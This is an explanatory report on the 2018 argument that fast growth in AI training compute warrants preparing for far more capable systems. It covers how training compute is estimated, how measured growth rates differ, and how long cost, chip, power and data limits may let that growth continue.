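# From growth in training compute to preparing for far more capable AI

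## The argument from compute growth to preparation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has grown enormously in the largest training runs since 2012. Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at the AI laboratory OpenAI measured that growth in *AI and compute* (May 2018) and concluded that it was worth preparing for AI systems far more capable than any that existed then.

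People still argue from compute growth to preparation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued to 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. Researchers cannot reliably predict which capabilities would follow or when, so the report recommends making contingency plans for several scenarios. This argument is short, but it can fail at several separate points.

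### Training, inference and the units

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers find the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. A computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the process with the next example. In pre-training, the first stage for a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights according to how well the model did.

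The operations in a training run can be counted. One example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network whose success turned researchers towards neural networks. By OpenAI's count, passing one image forward through AlexNet took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which triples the total per image. The network went through its training set of 1.2 million images 90 times, so the whole run took about 5 × 10^17 operations. This took two graphics cards five to six days. A larger network, more examples or more passes would each have increased the total.

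Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. OpenAI's chart ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) uses a figure for AlphaGo Zero that converts to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above AlexNet. The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a language model from xAI, as the largest known training run to date, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is about 3,000 times the compute used for AlphaGo Zero and about a billion times that used for AlexNet.

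Growth rates can be given as a yearly multiple or as a doubling time, which is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every T months multiplies by 2^(12/T) each year. For example, doubling every 24 months means growing about 1.4x a year, and growing 5x a year means doubling every 5.2 months.

Inference is the use of a trained model. When somebody asks a question, the computation runs forward through the network and the weights don't change. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but popular products answer a great many questions. Hernandez gave an example when asked about the 2018 work in *#78*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He recalled that Google's staff once calculated that if perhaps a fifth of searches came in by voice, the company would have to double its data centres just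 to run the speech model.

The 2018 argument concerns only training compute, which has since become harder to separate from other uses. Reasoning models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, so extra inference compute now improves their answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the improvement since January 2025 to this and to further training after pre-training. Laboratories also use a lot of compute on experiments that never become products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how the largest developers divide their compute among research, training and inference. A figure for the largest training run therefore leaves out much of what goes into a current system.

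It also leaves out improvements in method. If a better algorithm reaches the old performance with a twenty-fifth of the compute, each FLOP achieves as much as 25 did before. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year. Hernandez estimated this gain at 25x for image recognition between 2012 and 2018. Multiplied by the 300,000-fold growth in raw compute, that gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

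### What OpenAI argued in 2018

OpenAI began from three factors that drive progress in AI: algorithmic innovation, data, and the compute available for training. It measured compute because compute is "unusually quantifiable", while algorithms and data are hard to track. Hernandez said two years later, as Koehler and colleagues record, that the work had not shown whether compute was more important than the other factors, only that it deserved some attention and was very measurable.

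OpenAI measured the amount of compute used to train a single model. The speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre would have been easier to look up, but OpenAI thought compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It found that this figure had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, or about tenfold a year, with a doubling time of 3.4 months (OpenAI had first published 3.5). If it had doubled every two years, the pace OpenAI gave for Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. Better chips explained part of the rise, but most of it came from researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and employers willing to pay for them.

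OpenAI thought the growth in training compute could continue for several more years. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers could combine several of the new techniques for spreading a training run over many chips. There was also room to spend more, since the hardware behind the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. As long as the trend continued, OpenAI thought it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities".

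OpenAI gave much less space to the link from compute to capability. It wrote that more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance, "at least within many current domains", but conceded that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. An appendix lists important results that needed very little compute, including the most consequential result of 2017, the transformer, which is the network design behind most of today's leading models. OpenAI estimated that it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 operations), roughly a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used in the same year, so anyone who watched only the top of the compute chart would have missed it.

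Whether compute is still the best thing to measure is now in dispute, partly because of OpenAI. In late 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how badly a pre-trained model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that perplexity covers only pre-training and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's own graph. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them to later training and the move to reasoning models. Unlike compute, which is an input, perplexity measures a result, but neither would have shown that progress well.

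### The five premises

OpenAI's post is brief, and some of the steps it needs are only implied. Written out, there are five premises:

1. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fast.
2. It will go on growing for a time.
3. More compute gives more capability.
4. Systems that much more capable could do serious harm.
5. Preparation takes longer than the warning available.

If all five hold, it makes sense to start preparing before the systems exist. OpenAI gave data for past growth and reasons to expect more of it, discussed capability in a few sentences, and largely assumed the rest. A month later, its co-founder Greg Brockman gave members of the US Congress a fuller version of the argument in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, which fills some of these gaps.

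Past growth is the most secure of the five. It can be tested by measuring past training runs, and OpenAI aimed to estimate each run's compute to within a factor of two or three. Even if the estimates were three times too low at the start of the chart and three times too high at the end, compute would still have grown more than 30,000-fold. The more serious doubts are about which runs belong on the chart and how fast compute has grown since 2018.

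Whether training compute keeps growing depends on money, chips and electricity, so projecting those limits tests the premise. Carey made the first such projection within two months of the post. He calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically. This is broadly consistent with the original claims, since OpenAI had claimed only "several more years" and Brockman at least five, but it does show that the premise will eventually stop holding. Because nobody knows when, it is safer to use more than one projection in the rest of the argument. This report uses three, called sustained growth, slowing growth and flat spending.

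The argument depends most on the premise that more compute gives more capability. Testing it takes two steps: working out how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, then accounting for better algorithms and for AI systems that help with AI research. Brockman suggested that compute could contribute more than its share because it can also produce data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, so it did not depend on a limited supply of human examples. But Brockman said "we don't know" whether compute plus near-term improvements in algorithms would be enough for artificial general intelligence, by which OpenAI meant systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, even read the same growth figures the opposite way, as a sign that each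 unit of compute had contributed less than people thought.

Data on training compute cannot establish the premise that more capable AI could cause serious harm. OpenAI's post mentions safety and malicious use without describing either. Brockman named rapid change as the core danger, because a society could end up somewhere undesirable before it noticed where it was heading. He also described systems that cause damage by blindly pursuing a badly specified goal, and a military race that pushes a state to deploy a system before anyone has verified that it is safe. In 2018 there was little opportunity to observe these mechanisms. Putting dates on the trends makes the premise easier to test, because forecasters then have to name the capability they expect. Choosing preparations requires naming the harm too, since a measure against misuse by outsiders may do nothing about a system with a badly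 specified goal.

The last premise is that preparation must begin before dangerous systems are visibly close. Someone could accept everything so far and still prefer to wait. Brockman's reply was that "we don't have the luxury of waiting". Whether he was right depends on how the lead time for a measure, the time between deciding on it and having it work, compares with the warning available. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a safeguard that takes four years to build would come into use when the largest training runs were roughly 600 times larger than when it was ordered.

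Slow institutions can delay the use of AI as well as the safeguards. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of physicians. This delay offers some protection in sectors like medicine, but not against a system that somebody can misuse on the day of its release.

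### A conditional conclusion

OpenAI's recommendation begins with "as long as this trend continues", so this reason for preparing would weaken if growth in compute stopped. Other reasons might remain, because better algorithms could keep raising capability and existing systems would still be there, but those reasons would need their own evidence.

OpenAI also cautioned that past trends are not sufficient to predict how long the growth will last, "or what will happen while it continues". Even if we knew exactly how much compute would be available in the future, we still wouldn't know what the resulting systems could do. OpenAI therefore based its case on a possibility rather than a forecast, writing that even the "reasonable potential" for rapid increases in capability made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use.

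This reasoning resembles how people think about insurance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose past growth is established and each of the other four premises has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. That is far too high to ignore if the harm would be severe and preparation is inexpensive, though it is not a prediction that dangerous systems are coming. It may well be too low to justify a measure that is very expensive or hard to reverse. The argument therefore supports some preparations much better than others, and how much it justifies depends on the probability one can defend for each premise.

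The early recommendations were for inexpensive measures. When OpenAI extended its data back to 1959, it suggested more public funding for academic AI research. Brockman asked Congress to invest in measuring AI progress and in the foundations of international coordination, and advised "neither panic nor a lack of caution". Hernandez, who was more reserved, told Koehler and colleagues that the compute data had been a "modest update" towards expecting more progress, but that he did not think they made a definitive case. He thought the measurement belonged somewhere in people's arguments about the future of AI, though it was "not really clear" where.

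## Measuring how fast training compute has grown

Almost all the evidence that training compute has grown fast comes from estimates. Developers often leave out of their papers how much compute they used, so researchers estimate it from what the papers do include. They either count the operations a training run needed or calculate how many operations its chips could have done in the time the run took.

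### Two ways to estimate a training run

OpenAI used both methods on AlexNet. The first method, already worked through, multiplies operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes. OpenAI's result was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

The hardware method ignores the design of the network and looks at the machines:

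training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. AlexNet's two graphics cards each had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, and OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation over five and a half days (475,000 seconds). Training therefore took about 2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is 7% above the count.

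The two methods don't always agree so well. For a Google project that trained 12,800 networks in search of a good design, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting and 31 from the hardware. In *Estimation*, its guide to filling in its database, Epoch AI prefers counting when there is enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation, which is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs.

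For a modern language model the count reduces to a short rule. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its size is the number of its parameters, which are mostly the weights. In the forward pass each token costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs twice as much again, which makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

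Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's table of notable models. We can check this with the hardware method too. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation this run would take roughly 27 million chip-hours, or 70 days on 16,000 chips.

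Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so only those active parameters count in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token, and Epoch AI lists its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 235 billion would give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and suggest that Alibaba had used more compute than Meta, when it had used about an eighth as much as Meta did.

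How much to trust an estimate of training compute depends on what the developer disclosed. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is in the weakest grade because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Taken literally, that interval runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper end is higher than the central estimate for Grok 4, released more than two years later. Such errors partly cancel across hundreds of models, provided they don't lean in one direction, but they don't average out in a comparison between two models.

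### Why the measured rates differ

Researchers estimate the growth rate of training compute by plotting its logarithm against publication date and finding the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The arithmetic is simple, so estimates differ mostly because researchers choose different models and years.

OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems dating back to 1952, chosen mainly for citations, historical importance or a clear advance on earlier results. Epoch AI later fitted a trend to 428 notable models published since 2010. Its *Trends in AI* also gives a separate growth rate for frontier language models, those among the most capable when released.

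| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selected large results | 2012–2018 | about 10x | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 2012–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models only | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | since 2010 | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

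Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.4x per year, but the regression table on the same page lists 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. After ten years, the two rates would differ by about a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

OpenAI's growth rate was a fair description of its period, though it is higher than the other estimates. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months when they restricted their own data to the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from December 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go. They had 31 models from those years, compared with OpenAI's 15. The lower rates appear only when later years are included.

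Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that training compute followed a single trend, doubling every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months after that. The other is that a second group of models split off in late 2015, when a few companies began to use 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend implied. A single line fitted to both groups would then be too steep, because the models that used the most compute all came late in the period. Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second explanation, partly because the compute used to train ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months throughout.

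They weren't confident in it, though, because they had picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a statistical cutoff that reproduced the selection. Moving the cutoff so that 32 models counted as large-scale instead of 20 changed the group's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the estimate depends little on the exact boundary. The small number of models creates more uncertainty, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months for the large-scale trend.

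Training compute later grew faster than that slower trend predicted. The largest model in the data behind the trend was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2021, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling every 9.9 months from there gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which used an estimated 25 times as much. A forecaster who had replaced OpenAI's rate with this one would have lowered their forecast too much.

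The growth rate for frontier language models is the most relevant one for an argument about the most capable systems, and the sustained growth scenario assumes it continues. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for this rate. Over five years, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at 4x a year and nearly 7,800 at 6x, so even this narrow interval leaves total growth quite uncertain.

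### Testing the 2018 trend

Training compute has grown much more slowly since 2017 than OpenAI's trend of tenfold growth a year would have predicted. OpenAI's chart ended near AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017 and which OpenAI estimated at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4 came out 7.7 years later. Tenfold growth a year over that time would have multiplied compute by about 50 million, putting the largest run in mid-2025 at nearly 10^31 FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the projection is about 17,000 times too high.

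OpenAI did not project its trend as far as 2025, and the largest training runs had already fallen behind it by 2021. Lyzhov found in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend in 2021 would have required a run about 100 times the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

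On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the error comes from the high starting point. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, and that no other developer published a run of similar size until 2020. Outside DeepMind's game-playing systems, the largest run on OpenAI's chart was Google's 2016 translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days, or 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If that had been the record in October 2017, tenfold growth a year would have led to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP by mid-2025, and the projection would still be 700 times too high.

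AlphaGo Zero also made the measured growth look faster, because it was the line's endpoint. Excluding DeepMind's game-playing systems, the record grew about 6.7x a year between AlexNet and October 2017. Projecting from the translation system at that rate gives 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 30 times too high. So AlphaGo Zero accounts for roughly two-thirds of the error once its effect on the slope is included. The remaining factor of 30 looks like a real slowdown, from 6.7x to about 4.3x a year. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were three times too low, the projection would still be ten times too high.

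These calculations are uncertain because OpenAI did not know how much data Google had used for the production version of its translation system. It multiplied its estimate by about 32, the midpoint between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, so the alternative starting point could easily be three times too high or too low. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero is also easier to justify now than in 2018, when nobody could know that its record would stand for years. But an analyst in 2018 could have removed it and noticed how much the rate changed.

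Sevilla and colleagues estimated how quickly training compute doubled among models that had set compute records since 2016, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With those two models included, the doubling time was 8.5 months, but the 95% interval ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Without them, it was 7.5 months, and the fitted line explained 93% of the variation instead of 66%.

Lyzhov's comparison has the opposite bias to a trend line that ends at AlphaGo Zero. It starts there, so it makes growth look too slow. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which made it look as if scaling had nearly stopped. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute then grew about 4.5x a year in the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

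AlphaGo Zero's figure is now in some doubt. Epoch AI currently lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate and less than it lists for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Epoch AI gives no reason for the difference in its table, but the two organizations may have counted different things as training. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and choosing each move took hundreds of forward passes or more, so playing the games took far more compute than adjusting the weights afterwards. An estimate that left out the games would be much lower. If the new figure is right, Google's translation system did hold the record at the end of 2017.

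### Why measurement has become harder

In 2018 the developers of the largest systems usually published enough detail for others to estimate their training compute. That is no longer true, and the developers of the leading 2026 models have not disclosed theirs. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, though larger runs may well have taken place since. When the largest runs are missing from the data, recent growth looks slower than it is.

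Researchers can partly fill the gap with benchmark results. They fit curves to models whose compute and scores are both known, then use the curves to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI uses this method when little other information is available, but warns that anyone studying how benchmark performance depends on compute must exclude these estimates, because they are derived from that relationship. Our World in Data marks each model's compute as either reported by the developer or estimated by Epoch AI.

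Even if developers disclosed their training compute in full, the largest run would be a less reliable guide to growth than it used to be. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-2 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times that of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Instead it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

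Epoch AI attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on the training that follows pre-training, and expects the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Its comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are also counted. Looking only at final runs would therefore give the impression that OpenAI was scaling down in a year when it was expanding its research.

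Reinforcement learning complicates both methods. The rule of six covers only tokens that the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard many of them. An outsider would need to know how many attempts there were and how long they ran, which developers rarely disclose.

Utilisation is a problem for the hardware method because generating text keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and its appendix uses a range as low as 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. Taking the middle of each range, a month of reinforcement learning would involve two to seven times fewer operations than a month of pre-training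 on the same chips.

How much this matters depends on how large the stage is. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, mostly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists V3 at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 at 4.0 × 10^24, so the extra training added less than a fifth. For R1, released in early 2025, an error of several times in the estimate for the extra training would have changed the total by a much smaller factor. The same error would matter much more for a model that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

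The alternative is to measure R&D compute, which covers all of a laboratory's training runs and experiments but not the compute that serves its customers. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. They found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

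The choice of measure can change the direction of the trend as well as its size. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If OpenAI's costs fell at that pace, its R&D compute grew about 2.7x from 2024 to 2025. Over the same period, the compute used in the final training run for its flagship model fell.

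The two measures suit different purposes. The final run is closer to what OpenAI charted in 2018, and legal thresholds generally refer to the training of a particular model. R&D compute better indicates how much a laboratory can try out. Using it also avoids having to decide where one model's training stops, but outsiders have to infer it from a company's spending or the number of chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of this kind for five leading developers, in units equal to the capacity of one H100 chip. These estimates date only from September 2026, so there is no long record like the one for training runs.

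### Signs of a bad estimate

A reader who meets a compute figure in an argument can check it for several common faults:

- The calculation multiplies chips by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. For a typical large run, that makes the result two to three times too high.
- The estimate doesn't state the number format. Chips do more operations a second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one chip but not the format, which by Epoch AI's reckoning could change the total fourfold.
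- Someone has counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which halves the total, and then compared it with a figure that counts them as two.
- A comparison sets one final run beside a total for many runs. OpenAI's figure for Google's search over network designs includes all 12,800 networks, whereas Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run.
- A growth rate comes without a list of the models behind it, or changes a great deal when one of them is removed.

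Such faults moved estimates of the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, by a factor of 40. An early calculation based on DeepMind's blog post gave 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that 600 agents, the separate players in the system, had each trained for 14 days. Lyzhov thought this misread the post and instead used the later scientific paper, getting 2 × 10^23 FLOP from 12 agents training for 44 days. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused individual chips with boards that each hold several, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest estimate would mean that OpenAI's trend was still roughly on track in 2019, while the lowest is less than half the compute that OpenAI attributed to AlphaGo Zero two years earlier.

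## Projecting how long the growth can last

Carey's 2018 estimate of how long OpenAI's trend could last depends on what the largest experiment cost, how fast that cost was rising, and the most anyone could pay.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments leading up to it, at about $10 million. Compute was growing tenfold in slightly under a year, while the price of a unit of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. That is how he got his figure of a tenfold rise in cost every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His ceiling was 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, about the share that the Manhattan Project had taken. That is 20,000 times $10 million, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, and the trend would cover it in 5 to 6 years. A private company would have to stop sooner. If it could spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, it would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5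 years. (Carey's formula contains a small slip: it uses the years per tenfold increase where it needs the tenfold increases per year. Correcting it brings the $200 billion ceiling forward by about half a year.)

Growth slowed long before anyone reached the ceiling. Carey's figures implied that the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, 400 times less. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly while small clusters of graphics cards were enough, but that runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Carey had called his figures upper bounds, and said the trend might stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than people expected.

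We can repeat his calculation with newer numbers. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5x a year, and 1% of US GDP is now a little over $300 billion. Starting from $500 million in 2024, costs would reach that ceiling in just over five years, or around 2029. Some limits other than money could take effect earlier.

### More chips, longer runs, better chips

A training run can use more compute with more chips, more time, or faster chips. Epoch AI estimated how much each has contributed to compute growth among large models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one of the three factors.

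For frontier language models since 2020, training time has grown closer to 1.4x a year. If chips also get 1.4x faster each year, total growth of 5x requires the number of chips to rise about 2.5x a year. The 2.5x is what remains after dividing 5x by the other two rates, so it also includes any improvement in utilisation. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth now comes from buying or renting more chips.

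Longer runs are likely to stop helping first. A developer that starts a run today is largely committed to today's chips and methods, whereas one that waits can use better ones. Epoch AI used this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing. Suppose that methods improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x, so the same spending becomes 4.05x as productive each year. If the run must finish on a fixed date, a run of d years delivers effective compute proportional to d / 4.05^d. A longer run raises the numerator because the chips work for longer, but it also raises the denominator because the technology is older. The fraction is largest when d = 1/ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

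A run can go somewhat past this limit with little loss. By the same formula, a 12-month run delivers only 6% less than one of ideal length, but an 18-month run delivers 30% less. If methods improved 6x a year instead of 3x, the best length would fall to under six months.

On current trends, the longest training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless something else made up the difference. Developers could try to do that by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites, but both depend on how quickly they can get more chips into operation.

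### Why larger clusters take longer

The time it takes to obtain compute increases with the amount. In an essay that uses spending data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each scale of investment by a single laboratory:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
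| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Between the first row and the last, investment rises by four orders of magnitude and the lead time by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time.

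Longer lead times wouldn't slow growth much if investors were willing to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, but Epoch AI thinks the returns are too uncertain for that. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for one step, wait until its products show a return, and then decide on the next. Each step then takes longer than the last, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI accounts for the longer lead times and puts the date at around 2035.

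How much the lead time grows is uncertain. The same essay puts the increase at eight months in one place, but also calls four months plausible. Events since then suggest the delay is smaller than the central estimate. The essay forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

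That record may now stand for a while. Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, has a capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts nothing much larger until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. A year-long pause would be hard to tell from the start of a slowdown while it was happening.

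### Power, chips and data

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
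| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The delays in the last row arise because a network's layers must run one after another and because processing more examples in parallel eventually stops helping. Taking all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute, would probably be feasible. It expected power to limit growth first, followed by chips.

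The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1-405B, which needed 27 megawatts for training. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x more energy-efficient, shorter number formats to save another 2x, and runs to last 3x as long, spreading the energy use over more time. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so delivering that much power to a few places is harder than generating it. In later work with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

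The 2024 estimate of supply now looks cautious. Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, that the largest company would control a third of it, and that this company could use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts. OpenAI forecasts that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. This is the company's own forecast, and it includes power for serving customers. Still, if OpenAI gets anywhere near that number, it will have about as much power in 2027 as the 2024 study assumed the largest company would have in 2030.

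Chip supply depends on three main components. Logic dies do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory supplies them with data, and advanced packaging joins the two with very short connections. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

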